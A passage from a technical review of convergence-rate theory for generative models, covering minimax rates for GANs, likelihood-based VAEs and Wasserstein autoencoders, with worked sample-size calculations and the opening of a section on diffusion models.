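This rate is the best possible without assuming smoothness, but storing the training images achieves the same rate, so a GAN that memorised its data would satisfy the theorem.

### Restricting the discriminators

To benefit from a smooth density, a GAN needs discriminators that do not detect the gaps between data points. Liang showed that using every test function of smoothness γ as a discriminator gives an error that shrinks at the rate n^(-γ/d) when γ is below d/2, which is slower than the minimax rate. Stéphanovitch and colleagues explain that such a large class can distinguish a set of points from a smooth distribution, so the GAN responds to the positions of individual data points.

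Liang's remedy was to smooth the sample and then fit a distribution to the smoothed version. Chae credits an early version of Liang's paper as the first study of convergence rates for GANs. Singh and colleagues developed a similar theory, which Uppal and colleagues generalised. All three assume that the data have a density in the full D-dimensional space. With such data, Liang's estimator reaches the minimax rate under adversarial losses. However, his procedure differs from GAN training because it integrates over the whole space and uses an entire class of smooth functions as discriminators. Chae also objects that kernel and wavelet estimators reach the same rates in this setting, so the results can't explain why GANs outperform those estimators.

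Puchkin and colleagues obtained minimax rates for the original 2014 GAN, whose objective contains logarithms. They measure error in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation, takes its maximum value whenever two distributions do not overlap. This makes the divergence useless for data on an unknown surface, and their theorem covers only the case d = D. Christensen and colleagues note that the theorem also requires smooth activation functions and as many noise coordinates as data coordinates.

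Chae studies distributions that have no density in the full space. He assumes that each data point is g(Z) plus Gaussian noise of size σ in every coordinate, where g is a smooth map from a low-dimensional space, and estimates the distribution of g(Z). To keep 𝒟 small, he builds it from 𝒢. For every pair of distributions the generators can produce, 𝒟 contains the one function of slope at most 1 that best separates the pair. The discriminator error is then essentially zero, and 𝒟 is only about as complex as the set of pairs of generators.

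The rate follows from a short calculation. A map with β + 1 derivatives produces a density of smoothness β. With s parameters, a generator can approximate such a map to within about s^(-(β+1)/d), while the sampling error of a class with s parameters is about √(s/n). Setting the two equal gives an error of

n^(-(β+1)/(2β+2+d)),

to which Chae adds a term proportional to σ and the optimisation error. His lower bound for all estimators is n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)), so the two denominators differ by 2. With β = 2, d = 10 and constants of 1, a W1 error of 0.1 takes about 215,000 samples at Chae's rate and 46,000 at the optimal one. Stéphanovitch and colleagues quote a slower rate for Chae, apparently because his β is the smoothness of the map and theirs is the smoothness of the density.

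Chae conjectured that the lower bound was the true rate. He pointed out that his discriminators are not neural networks and that nobody could compute them, but he still took the result as evidence about real GANs, whose discriminators usually resemble their generators in architecture and size. His rate is faster than the one known for likelihood methods, which include VAEs.

### Reaching the optimal rate

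Stéphanovitch and colleagues close the gap. In their model, the noise U is uniform on the d-dimensional torus, which is the unit cube with opposite faces glued together, and the data are X = g\*(U) for an unknown map g\* into D-dimensional space. The map has smoothness β + 1 because it needs one more derivative than the density, for the same reason as the surface in the previous section. A constant K bounds the map's derivatives. The torus has no edges, so there is no boundary where the density would suddenly drop to zero.

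Their generators are sums of wavelets, which are localised waves of many widths, and small neural networks approximate each wavelet. The narrowest wavelet has width h = n^(-1/(2β+d)), the best kernel width from the classical problem with d in place of D. Each output coordinate needs about h^(-d) coefficients, or 19,000 for a million samples with d = 10 and β = 2, ignoring constants.

The improvement over Chae comes from a tighter bound on the sampling error. Chae bounds it by √(s/n), with s = h^(-d) parameters, as though each discriminator could vary by a fixed amount at every scale. But a function of slope at most 1 varies by at most h over a distance h, so the fine details of the discriminators contribute h·√(h^(-d)/n). This is the W1 noise of a kernel estimator from the previous section. Balancing it against a generator error of h^(β+1) gives the optimal rate, n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)), up to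 logarithmic factors.

Stéphanovitch and colleagues prove their results in three settings:

| Target distribution | Discriminators | Explicit networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth image of the torus, including one with corners or self-intersections | The best separating function for each pair of generators | No |
| A smooth density filling all D dimensions | Sums of wavelets | Yes |
| A smooth density on a surface that is a smooth, one-to-one image of the torus | Sums of wavelets | Yes |

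The first setting is the most general and even allows the map g\* to collapse part of the torus to a point with positive mass. But its discriminators are of Chae's kind, and each metric requires a different set. The second setting is a preliminary step toward the third. Its estimator fits an explicit density instead of a generator and offers no direct way to draw samples. Only the third setting has both a real GAN and discriminators that can be written as networks.

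### From a weak metric to W1

In the third setting, the discriminators approximate test functions of smoothness β + 1, which are much smoother than the functions that define W1. Training against them controls only a weak metric, d_(β+1), which could miss important differences. The central result of the paper, an interpolation inequality, shows that this cannot happen when both distributions are smooth:

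W1(μ̂, μ) ≤ C · d_(β+1)(μ̂, μ)^((β+1)/(2β+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

For the metric with test functions of any smoothness γ between 1 and β + 1, the exponent is (β+γ)/(2β+1).

The ripples from the classical lower bound explain the exponent (β+1)/(2β+1). Ripples of width h and the greatest permitted height, about h^β, contribute h^(β+1) to W1 and h^(2β+1) to the weak metric, and raising the second quantity to this exponent gives the first. Lower ripples also satisfy the inequality. Without a smoothness condition, tall and very narrow ripples could make W1 large while barely affecting the weak metric.

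The proof also has to compare two distributions that lie on different surfaces. It projects each generated point onto the true surface, then separates the difference between the distributions into the effect of moving the points and the difference between two densities on the true surface. The projection works only if the surfaces are close, so the inequality holds only when the weak metric is below some constant.

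When β + 1 < d/2, the optimal rate in the weak metric is n^(-(2β+1)/(2β+d)). The inequality converts this to n^(-(β+1)/(2β+d)), the optimal W1 rate. A single trained GAN is therefore optimal for every γ from 1 to β + 1. When β + 1 ≥ d/2, the discriminators have smoothness d/2 instead, because errors in these metrics cannot fall faster than n^(-1/2) and more smoothness would not improve the rate.

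The wavelet discriminators are functions on the full D-dimensional space, so counting their complexity directly would bring D back into the exponent. However, the objective uses only their values on the data and on the generated points, and composing a discriminator with a generator gives a function on the d-dimensional torus. The complexity of these composed functions has d in its exponent. The discriminator networks also approximate the ideal discriminators rather coarsely, but the resulting error is a product of the coarseness and the distance between the generated and true distributions, so it shrinks as the generator improves.

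This argument supports an idea that first came from experiments. Stanczuk and colleagues found that Wasserstein GANs work because their discriminators fail to approximate W1, and Chae reports that the exact W1 minimiser performed poorly in a simple simulation. Discriminators that can't distinguish a set of points from a smooth distribution have the same effect as smoothing the sample, without the need to choose a kernel.

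### Assumptions and constants

The theorem for the third setting makes the following assumptions:

- The n data points are independent and free of noise. In the first setting, Stéphanovitch and colleagues also allow noise no larger than the error rate itself.
- The data lie exactly on one smooth torus-shaped surface without a boundary. A sphere does not qualify, and neither does a dataset that falls into separate clusters.
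- The map g\* has smoothness β + 1, with β at least 1, and the constant K bounds its derivatives.
- The surface does not cross or nearly touch itself, because its reach is at least 1/K.
- The map stretches every direction by a factor of at least 1/K, which keeps the density on the surface smooth and above a positive constant.
- The user knows d, β and K, since the network classes depend on them.
- The generators satisfy a numerical condition that keeps distant points of the torus from having nearly the same image.
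- Training finds the exact solution of the min-max problem.

The torus assumption may be the easiest of these to relax. According to Christensen and colleagues, Stéphanovitch presented work at the Oberwolfach workshop on smooth maps from Gaussian noise, the kind normally used in practice, that make the Wasserstein GAN optimal.

The constants depend on D, d, β and K, but Stéphanovitch and colleagues do not say how. The theorem is weaker in this respect than Divol's theorem for his kernel estimator, whose constants do not depend on D. Chae's constant may also depend on D. The curse of dimensionality could therefore still be present in the constants.

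The size of the discriminator is a more concrete problem. A wavelet basis in D dimensions has about 2^D types of wavelet, and covering a D-dimensional ball at width h takes on the order of h^(-D) positions for each type. With D = 3,072, d = 10, β = 2 and a million samples, h^(-D) alone is about 10^1317. Using only the wavelets near the data would not solve the problem, because the 2^D types overlap at every point, and 2^3072 is about 10^925. The complexity that enters the error bound does not have D in its exponent, but the network itself is exponentially large. Stéphanovitch and colleagues describe their classes as tractable, in contrast to earlier optimal estimators, but nobody could build this GAN for images, and they left numerical experiments to future work. Their result is best read as a proof that the GAN objective can be statistically optimal.

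### The original objective

In the original GAN, the discriminator outputs the probability that a data point is real. We can write this probability as 1/(1 + e^(−w(x))) for some function w, and the generator then minimises the maximum over w of

E[−log((1 + e^(−w(X)))/2)] + E[−log((1 + e^(w(g(Z))))/2)].

If w can be any function, the maximum is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so Puchkin and colleagues cannot treat data on a surface. Kunkel and Trabs instead limit the slope of w to a constant L above 2. In a summary in the report by Christensen and colleagues, Trabs explains that this makes the objective compatible with W1, even when the distributions do not overlap.

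Training the objective to a value of v guarantees only a W1 error of order √v. When w is small, the objective is roughly half the difference between the averages of w under the two distributions, minus a term proportional to the average of w². If the best function of slope 1 has averages that differ by Δ, scaling it down to a size of about Δ gives an objective of order Δ². In Kunkel and Trabs's bound, the sampling error is n^(-1/(2m)), where m is the number of noise coordinates, and the approximation errors also appear under square roots.

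With m = 10 and constants of 1, reducing the sampling term to 0.1 takes 10^20 samples, compared with 10^10 for the raw sample. The bound may well be loose, and it does not show that the original GAN is worse than the Wasserstein version. The bound's advantage is that it covers ordinary ReLU networks and allows m to be chosen independently of D.

### The dimension and tails of the noise

In practice d is unknown, so the number of noise coordinates m is a guess. If m is larger than d, the generator can ignore the extra coordinates. A generator can also work with m smaller than d, because a smooth curve can come close to every point of a surface if it folds back and forth often enough, even though it can't cover the surface. Wang and colleagues use this idea to prove that a generator can approximate a distribution on a compact d-dimensional surface from noise of any dimension, even a single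 number between 0 and 1, if the density stays above a positive constant.

The network width needed to reach a W1 error of ε grows like a fixed power of 1/ε when m > d, but the width needed in the construction for m ≤ d grows faster than any fixed power. A generator trained on n samples has a W1 error of order n^(-1/(d+δ)) for any m, but it needs a far larger network when m ≤ d.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this by training networks directly on a computed W1 distance, without a discriminator. Two hidden layers of 10 units were enough to fill a square from two-dimensional noise. With one-dimensional noise, they used five layers of 200 units to reach similar accuracy. For a cylinder in three dimensions, the corresponding networks had three layers of 25 units and seven layers of 250. The small networks, which had m = d, also suggest that the theorem overstates the network size needed in that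 case. The theorem groups m = d with the cases that need large networks because its construction requires a spare coordinate.

The theory of Stéphanovitch and colleagues bounds the generator's derivatives by K, so it does not cover a heavily folded generator, whose derivatives are enormous. A generator with too few noise coordinates may therefore still converge, but their theory does not show that it does so at the faster rate. Wang and colleagues also do not guarantee that training finds the folded solution. It seems safer to overestimate d than to underestimate it.

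The noise distribution imposes a different limit. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, show that broad classes of GANs and VAEs with Gaussian noise can produce only light-tailed samples, in which extreme values are very rare. If the generator has slope at most L, a standard inequality shows that the probability of a given output coordinate lying more than t from its mean is at most 2·exp(−t²/(2L²)), or about 3 × 10^(-8) at t = 6L. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls only like a power of t, so for large enough t the generator must produce such extreme values far too rarely, however much data it is trained on.

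Tam and Dunson demonstrate the problem on financial data, where large price movements are common, and extend their result to diffusion models. The problem matters much less for images because pixel values are bounded. The optimality theorems in this section are consistent with their result because they assume bounded data or, in Chae's case, a bounded distribution plus small Gaussian noise.

### Generators that fool every practical discriminator

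Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, a generator need not be close to the true distribution even when no discriminator of practical size can tell the two apart. A discriminator of practical size here is a ReLU network whose depth, number of units and slope grow at most polynomially with the dimension. "Minimax" in the title refers to the solution of the GAN's min-max problem, not to the minimax rate.

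The assumption concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short string of m random bits into a longer string. No polynomial-size circuit can distinguish the longer string from truly random bits, except with an advantage smaller than one over any polynomial. Chen and colleagues assume that such generators exist even when each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Cryptographers widely believe this, and a leading candidate, proposed by Goldreich, has withstood several families of attack.

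The construction has four steps:

1. Each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits, so a ReLU network of constant size can compute it.
2. Groups of output bits serve as the binary digits of real numbers, which gives points that look uniformly distributed in a cube.
3. The network that defines the target distribution transforms these points, so the output looks like the target.
4. A steep function at the input turns Gaussian noise into values that are nearly always −1 or 1, so the generator can start from ordinary noise.

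No practical discriminator can have noticeably different average outputs on the fake and true distributions, because thresholding its output at a suitable value would then give a polynomial-size circuit that breaks the pseudorandom generator.

Yet the two distributions are far apart in W1. With m random input bits, the generator has only 2^m possible outputs before the fourth step, and the theorem applies to targets that lie at least a constant distance from every distribution on that many points. Chen and colleagues call such targets diverse. Examples include the uniform distribution on a cube and the output distributions of many random networks. With 1,000 input bits and D = 3,072, their bound on the volume of a ball implies that every distribution on 2^1,000 points is at least 6.5 away in W1 from the uniform distribution on the unit cube. For comparison, two random points in that cube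 are typically about 23 apart.

More data would not solve this problem, because the theorem concerns the exact averages under μ. A larger generator would not help either, because another generator can already produce the target perfectly. The GAN objective therefore has at least two nearly perfect solutions, one of which is wrong. Chen and colleagues do not show that training would find the wrong one. But in an experiment, a discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish the output of Goldreich's construction from uniform bits.

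An unconditional proof that a particular generator fools discriminators would be very hard to find. Chen and colleagues show that, for generators that stretch their input by slightly more than a constant factor, such a proof would settle long-standing questions about the power of circuits. This is true even if the discriminators have constant depth and only slightly more units than the data have coordinates.

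None of this contradicts the optimality theorem. The number of units in the wavelet discriminators of Stéphanovitch and colleagues grows exponentially with D, and Chen and colleagues observe that exponentially large discriminators can approximate every function that defines W1. Stéphanovitch and colleagues also require the trained generator to be one-to-one with bounded derivatives, whereas the cryptographic generator sends large regions of noise to the same output. The optimality theorem fixes D and K and lets n grow, so anything exponential in D is part of the constant. Chen and colleagues let the dimension grow, and polynomial and exponential size can be distinguished only in that setting.

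For GANs that people can train, the discriminator error Δ_𝒟 is therefore the weak point in the error bound. In theory, enormous discriminators can make it small, but with discriminators of polynomial size it can remain large even for targets that a small network generates exactly, unless some further property of the generator or the data prevents it.

### Counting duplicates

*Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tested the diversity of real GANs without a discriminator. It used the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. Similarly, if a generator produces N equally likely images, a batch of about 1.2·√N images has an even chance of containing a duplicate. The batch size at which duplicates start to appear therefore gives an estimate of N.

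Arora and Zhang used a computer to find the most similar pairs of images in each generated batch, then judged by eye whether they were duplicates. For a popular GAN design trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, batches of about 400 images contained duplicates at least half the time. They inferred that the GAN produced at most about 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, roughly as many as the training set contained. The estimate covers only GANs from 2017, and it is rough because a generator that produces a few faces very often would yield duplicates even if it could also produce billions of others.

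A distribution on N points has a W1 error of at least order N^(-1/d) on a d-dimensional surface, however well we place the points. With d = 10 and constants of 1, this bound is 0.30 for the estimated N of 160,000, about the same as the error of the raw training set. The optimal rate for β = 2 would give 0.07 with 200,000 samples. If the estimate of N is right, this GAN gained little from the smoothness that the optimality theorem relies on.

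Passing the test would not have proved the opposite, because the cryptographic generator with 1,000 input bits would also pass. It has up to 2^1000 different outputs, so finding a duplicate would take a batch of about 2^500 images.

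## Variational autoencoders

A VAE needs no discriminator. It defines a probability density over possible data points and is trained to make that density as high as possible at the training data. The minimax theorems for VAEs apply to the exact maximum-likelihood estimator. They do not cover the trained network, because training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and does so only approximately.

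### The likelihood and its lower bound

In the standard model, each data point is

X = g(Z) + ε,

where the code Z comes from a simple known distribution P, g is the decoder network, and ε is Gaussian noise of size σ in each of the D coordinates. Without the noise, X would have no density whenever Z has fewer coordinates than X. With the noise, the density at a point x is

p(x) = ∫ φ_σ(x − g(z)) dP(z),

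where φ_σ is the density of the noise. This is a mixture of Gaussian lumps of width σ, with their centres at the decoder's outputs. The maximum-likelihood estimator is the choice of g and σ, within given limits, that maximises the sum of log p(X_i) over the training data.

The integral is hard to compute. If g roughly preserves distances, only codes within about σ of the best one contribute much. With ten code coordinates and σ = 0.01, such codes make up about 10^(-20) of the code space, so an average over random codes would almost always miss them. The encoder solves this problem. For each x it gives a distribution q(z | x), usually Gaussian, over the codes that could plausibly have produced x. The exact distribution of those codes under the model is the posterior, p(z | x), and for any q

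log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

Since the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is never negative, the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, never exceeds the log-likelihood. It equals

ELBO(x) = E_q[log φ_σ(x − g(z))] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ P).

Apart from a constant that depends on σ, the first term is minus the squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ². The other term keeps the codes close to P. A few random codes from the encoder are enough to estimate both terms. VAE training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to increase the total. The ELBO equals the log-likelihood only if the encoder reproduces the posterior exactly. Otherwise, maximising it may not give the maximum-likelihood estimator, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

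### An optimal decoder with a one-number code

Kwon and Chae (2024), in *Minimax optimal density estimation using a shallow generative model*, prove that maximum likelihood reaches the classical minimax rate with almost the simplest decoder imaginable. It has one hidden layer, and its code is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1. They measure error in the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = (∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)^(1/2),

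which lies between 0 and √2 and is never smaller than the total variation distance. It suits likelihood methods because its square is comparable to the Kullback–Leibler divergence under mild conditions, up to logarithmic factors.

The true density has smoothness β and fills the whole D-dimensional space. Its tails must fall at least as fast as exp(−c‖x‖^τ) for some positive c and τ, and its derivatives must not be too large relative to the density. Gaussian densities satisfy these conditions for every β.

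The proof starts by approximating this density with a mixture of Gaussians of width σ. About σ^(-D) Gaussians achieve a Hellinger error of about σ^β. For β above 2, their centres have to follow a slightly sharper distribution than the true density, so that blurring by the Gaussians turns it back into the true one. If the centres followed the true density itself, the blurring would leave an error of order σ².

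Next, we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each Gaussian, each with length equal to its Gaussian's weight. The decoder sends every code in a piece to the centre of the corresponding Gaussian. A uniform code then selects each centre with the right probability, and the noise ε supplies the Gaussian around it. A ReLU network can't jump from one centre to the next, but it can move between them over a very short stretch of codes. This takes a number of hidden units proportional to the number of Gaussians.

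With about σ^(-D) parameters, the estimation error is about √(σ^(-D)/n). It equals the approximation error σ^β when σ = n^(-1/(2β+D)), which is also the best bandwidth for a kernel estimator. The resulting Hellinger error is n^(-β/(2β+D)), up to logarithmic factors.

In this construction, the code only selects a Gaussian from a list. For a million 32 by 32 images with β = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, the list contains about 982,000 Gaussians, nearly one per training image, each as wide as the best kernel. The construction therefore seems to have no advantage over kernel smoothing. A one-number code is enough because the noise fills all D dimensions, so the decoder's path only has to pass through the Gaussians' centres. Without noise, the path would have to fold densely, as in Wang and colleagues' GAN construction.

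The rate is optimal but still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, and it is little help in choosing a generative model. Kwon and Chae note that GANs, diffusion models and normalising flows (invertible networks with an exactly computable density) often outperform VAEs in practice. If a VAE with a one-number code is already optimal over smooth densities, optimality over that class can't explain the difference in performance. Kwon and Chae conclude that the explanation must involve additional structure in the distribution.

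The logarithmic factors are also large. For a density with Gaussian tails in ten dimensions, the theorem's error bound includes a factor of (log n)^32.5, which is about 10^37 for a million samples. With β = 2 and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is uninformative until n reaches about 10^734. An alternative proof for deep networks reduces the factor to a single log n, but it requires bounded data, a β of at most 2, and a map with β + 1 derivatives that turns uniform noise into the data.

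The alternative proof also gives a faster rate when this map is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, because the exponent then involves that smaller number of variables instead of D. If the coordinates of the data are independent, for example, each output depends on one code coordinate, and with β = 2 the error is n^(-2/5) for any D, up to constants and logarithms. However, the rate depends on the density's smoothness as well as the map's, because noise of size σ blurs the density by about σ^β. Kwon and Chae think this dependence may be an unavoidable weakness of VAEs and suggest that normalising flows might not share it.

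### Why likelihood fails on a surface

*A Likelihood Approach to Nonparametric Estimation of a Singular Distribution* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies the same estimator to data on or near a d-dimensional surface. As in Chae's GAN model, each data point is g\*(Z) plus Gaussian noise of size σ\*, and the aim is to estimate the distribution of g\*(Z) in W1.

Little noise makes this problem harder for maximum likelihood. A decoder that misses the surface by a distance δ loses about δ²/(2σ\*²) in log density at each nearby data point, so a miss of ten times the noise level costs 50. The decoder therefore has to be accurate on the scale of the noise, which takes many parameters, and each parameter adds to the estimation error. If g\* has β + 1 derivatives and the network has s parameters, the Hellinger error is about

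√(s/n) + s^(-(β+1)/d)/σ\*.

For noise of size n^(-α), the best s gives an error of n^(-(β+1−dα)/(2β+2+d)), up to logarithms. This error shrinks as n grows only if α is below (β+1)/d. With d = 10 and β = 2, the guarantee fails if the noise shrinks as fast as n^(-0.3), which is about 0.016 at a million samples.

Without noise, the data have no density, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to every model is infinite. Maximising the likelihood then no longer reduces this divergence, and can even favour memorisation. Suppose a large decoder traces a curve through every training point. As σ shrinks, the model's density at those points grows like σ^(-(D−1)), whereas for the true surface it grows only like σ^(-(D−d)). If d is above 1, the curve therefore has the higher likelihood for small enough σ.

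### Repairing the likelihood with noise

Chae and colleagues fix the estimator by adding Gaussian noise of size σ̃ to every training point. They fit the model to the noisy data, then discard the noise term and generate samples from g(Z) alone. The added noise gives the data a density and reduces the accuracy the decoder needs.

The drawback is that the noise blurs the surface. Assuming that the surface has positive reach, Chae and colleagues show that the W1 error is at most of the order of the Hellinger error plus the total noise, up to logarithmic factors. If the fitted noise were much larger than the actual noise, the fitted model would put noticeable mass away from the surface, where there are almost no data. Both noise levels must therefore be small, and removing the noise moves the mass only a short distance.

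More added noise reduces the Hellinger error but increases the blur. If the original noise is negligible, the best compromise makes the three quantities σ̃, √(s/n) and s^(-(β+1)/d)/σ̃ equal. The first equality gives s = n·σ̃², and substituting this into the second gives an error of

n^(-(β+1)/(2β+2+2d)),

up to logarithms. Any noise already in the data adds a term proportional to σ\*. If σ\* stays fixed as n grows, the bound never falls to zero, in keeping with the very slow rates for removing Gaussian noise.

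The exponent does not depend on D, but the rate is well short of optimal. The lower bound has 2β + d in the exponent's denominator, and Chae's GAN achieves 2β + 2 + d. Chae and colleagues call the difference "not significant", and reasonably add that likelihood methods are much easier to compute than the GAN. But with d = 10, β = 2 and constants of 1, reaching a W1 error of 0.1 takes about 460 million samples at the likelihood rate, 10,000 times the 46,000 needed at the optimal rate.

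For rougher densities, the bound is worse than the raw sample's rate of n^(-1/d). When d = 10, it improves on that rate only if β is above 1.5, and when β is 1 or less, it doesn't improve on it for any d. Chae and colleagues could not prove a matching lower bound for likelihood methods, so the estimator may converge faster than the bound implies.

Their theorem covers more than d-dimensional surfaces. As in the work of Kwon and Chae, g\* can be a composition of simpler functions, and the exponent then depends on the number of variables in the hardest step, the one with the most variables relative to its smoothness. If the coordinates are independent, this number is 1, so three derivatives give an error of n^(-3/8) for any number of coordinates. Chae and colleagues also try to cover surfaces such as the sphere by using an additional code coordinate to choose among overlapping patches. They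 acknowledge that this part isn't fully rigorous, because the map for each patch may lose smoothness at the edges.

The constants depend on D and could be large, because the added noise moves each data point by an amount proportional to √D. A more serious problem is that the underlying Hellinger bound holds only when the error is below a threshold that depends on D. In the proof, this threshold shrinks at least exponentially as D grows. So although the exponent in the rate avoids the curse of dimensionality, the sample size at which the theorem becomes informative could still be exponential in D. This is probably an artefact of the proof.

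### Testing the added noise

Chae and colleagues tested the method on curves in the plane, a sphere and a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, personality questionnaires, and two collections of 28 by 28 images. They trained with a tighter version of the ELBO that averages over ten codes from the encoder. On every dataset, an intermediate amount of noise gave the lowest estimated W1 error. On the plane curves, the error stopped falling as n grew when the added noise was too small or too large, as the theory predicts.

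The comparison with GANs is less clear. With the right amount of noise, the likelihood estimator had a lower W1 error than a GAN and a Wasserstein GAN on both image collections, but the GANs' images looked sharper. The GANs also did better on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a popular score that compares generated and real images using features from a trained image classifier. The FID, where lower is better, was 2.76 for the GAN, 4.19 for the Wasserstein GAN and 9.58 for the likelihood estimator.

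Chae and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. W1 between pixel values may be lower for blurred images, since a blurred digit can be closer to many real digits than a sharp digit whose strokes are in slightly different places. The estimated W1 also compares finite samples of at most about 10,000 images, so gaps between the images may account for much of the estimated distance. Whatever the cause, a better rate in pixel-space W1 does not guarantee better-looking pictures.

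### Generating under a condition

Kumar, Yang and Lin (2025), in *A Likelihood Based Approach to Distribution Regression Using Conditional Deep Generative Models*, extend the method to generators that take an input x. The model becomes Y = g(Z, x) + ε, so the output distribution may lie on a different surface for each input. They bound the Hellinger error for the noisy outputs and the Wasserstein error for the clean ones, both averaged over inputs. They also find that one should add noise when the data lie very close to the surface.

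Their rates depend only on the intrinsic dimension and smoothness of the generator, which now takes both Z and x as arguments. Without further structure, the intrinsic dimension is therefore d plus the number of input coordinates. The Hellinger bound has the same two terms as before, an estimation error and an approximation error divided by the noise level. If the balance for W1 also carries over, a generator with three derivatives and d = 10 needs a trillion examples for an error of 0.1 with five input coordinates, compared with 460 million with none. Structure can make the intrinsic dimension much smaller. For example, it is 1 for any number of inputs if the generator is a sum of functions of one variable each.

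### From maximum likelihood to a trained VAE

These theorems need only an approximate maximum of the likelihood. In Kwon and Chae's theorem, the average log-likelihood may be below the maximum by up to 1/48 of the squared Hellinger error, or about 0.0002 per data point for an error of 0.1. The ELBO maximiser meets this condition if, at the maximum-likelihood decoder, the encoder can match the posterior to within an average divergence of 0.0002.

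A Gaussian encoder can't match the posterior for the decoder in Kwon and Chae's proof. A data point typically lies near many of the Gaussians, but their latent values may be scattered between 0 and 1, because neighbours in a D-dimensional space can't all stay neighbours on a line. The posterior then consists of many separate spikes. If ten are equally likely and the encoder covers only one, the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by at least log 10, or about 2.3. Maximising the ELBO may well lead to a different and better-organised decoder, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that decoder's accuracy.

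*On Empirical Bayes Variational Autoencoder* (Tang and Yang, 2021) analyses the estimators that VAEs use in practice. It bounds their excess risk for both parametric and nonparametric density estimation. Excess risk is roughly how far a fitted model falls short of the best possible one under the chosen criterion. For Gaussian models, the paper finds that a good guarantee depends on the covariance matrices of the encoder and decoder.

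An encoder with the wrong fixed covariance can bias the estimated distribution, because the mismatch lowers the ELBO and training can reduce this loss by distorting the decoder. For example, if the posterior is Gaussian and the encoder's standard deviation is twice the posterior's, the ELBO is lower by about 0.8 nats per code coordinate, or 8 nats for ten coordinates.

The decoder's covariance also matters because too much noise makes the code useless, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) shows that deep Gaussian VAEs collapse when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. The noise alone then varies more than the data in every direction, so making the decoder's output depend on the code only worsens the fit.

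*Variational Excess Risk Bound for General State Space Models* extends the excess-risk approach to sequences, with a bound that depends explicitly on the number of sequences and their length. Neither this bound nor the ones above give a minimax rate for the maximiser of the ELBO.

Surendran, Godichon-Baggioni and Le Corff (2025), in *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders*, prove a convergence rate of log n/√n for VAEs trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two standard optimisation algorithms. Here n is the number of training iterations, not the number of samples, so this is not a dimension-free statistical rate. Running a million iterations on the same thousand images would make log n/√n about 0.014 without providing any new information about the distribution. Results of this kind for neural networks also usually guarantee only a small gradient, not the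 best possible solution.

The bound of Surendran and colleagues also applies to the tighter, multi-code objective that Chae and colleagues used. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (Rohleff and Schropp, 2026) shows most clearly how much such an objective can help, though only for statistical models of how patients respond to drugs. Rohleff and Schropp show that training on the ELBO converges to its stationary points, where the gradient is zero. If the algorithm instead draws codes from the encoder and reweights them by their probability under the model, it converges to stationary points of the likelihood itself, however well the encoder is trained. This closes the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood for those models, although a stationary point need not be the maximum that the minimax theorems assume.

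### Wasserstein autoencoders

A Wasserstein autoencoder replaces the likelihood with the sum of a reconstruction error and a penalty on the codes. The penalty only requires the codes of the whole dataset, taken together, to follow P, whereas a VAE pulls each data point's code distribution towards P, which can make the codes of different points overlap.

Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *A Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Autoencoders for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, prove that the expected value of this objective falls at the rate n^(-1/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, if the true encoder and decoder are Lipschitz. They define d by counting covering balls, as Weed and Bach do, so the data need not form a smooth surface. However, they assume that a smooth encoder with a smooth inverse maps the data onto the code space. They call this a strong assumption, and it rules out a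 sphere, for example.

A low objective doesn't by itself guarantee good samples. The decoder could behave wildly at codes that the encoder rarely produces but P does. If the decoder's slope is at most L, the triangle inequality prevents this:

W1(generated, true) ≤ L · W1(codes, P) + average reconstruction distance.

Chakraborty and Bartlett expect common regularisation methods to keep the slope under control, but they do not prove it.

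With d = 10 and constants of 1, an error of 0.1 takes 10^12 samples at Chakraborty and Bartlett's rate and 10^10 at the rate for the raw sample. Their W1 guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for storing the training images. Smoother maps improve the exponent, but if the penalty on the codes is W1, the exponent can't exceed one over the number of code coordinates. A penalty with smoother test functions avoids this limit but no longer controls W1 between the codes and P. Chakraborty and Bartlett leave open whether their rates are minimax optimal.

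They also trained Wasserstein autoencoders on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic images with either 2 or 16 underlying degrees of freedom. The errors were lower with 2, which agrees with the theory. But the code had only eight coordinates, too few to represent 16 degrees of freedom smoothly and invertibly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of intrinsic dimension on the sample size needed from the effect of the small code.

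## Diffusion models when the data fill the whole space

A diffusion model learns by regression, so its training loss equals, up to a constant, the error that the theorems need to control. This makes its theory simpler in one respect than that of a GAN or a VAE. Oko and colleagues used this fact to prove that diffusion models reach the minimax rate in total variation and nearly reach it in W1. Later work removes some of their assumptions, usually with a trade-off. All these results concern data with a density in D dimensions, so every rate has D in its exponent. Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* that such results cannot by themselves explain why the rate should depend on d when the data lie on a d-dimensional surface.

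### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process starts from a data point X_0, gradually shrinks it towards zero and adds Gaussian noise. In a short time dt, it moves a point x by −x·dt and adds noise of variance 2·dt to each coordinate. After time t the result is

X_t = m_t·X_0 + σ_t·Z, with m_t = e^(−t) and σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t),

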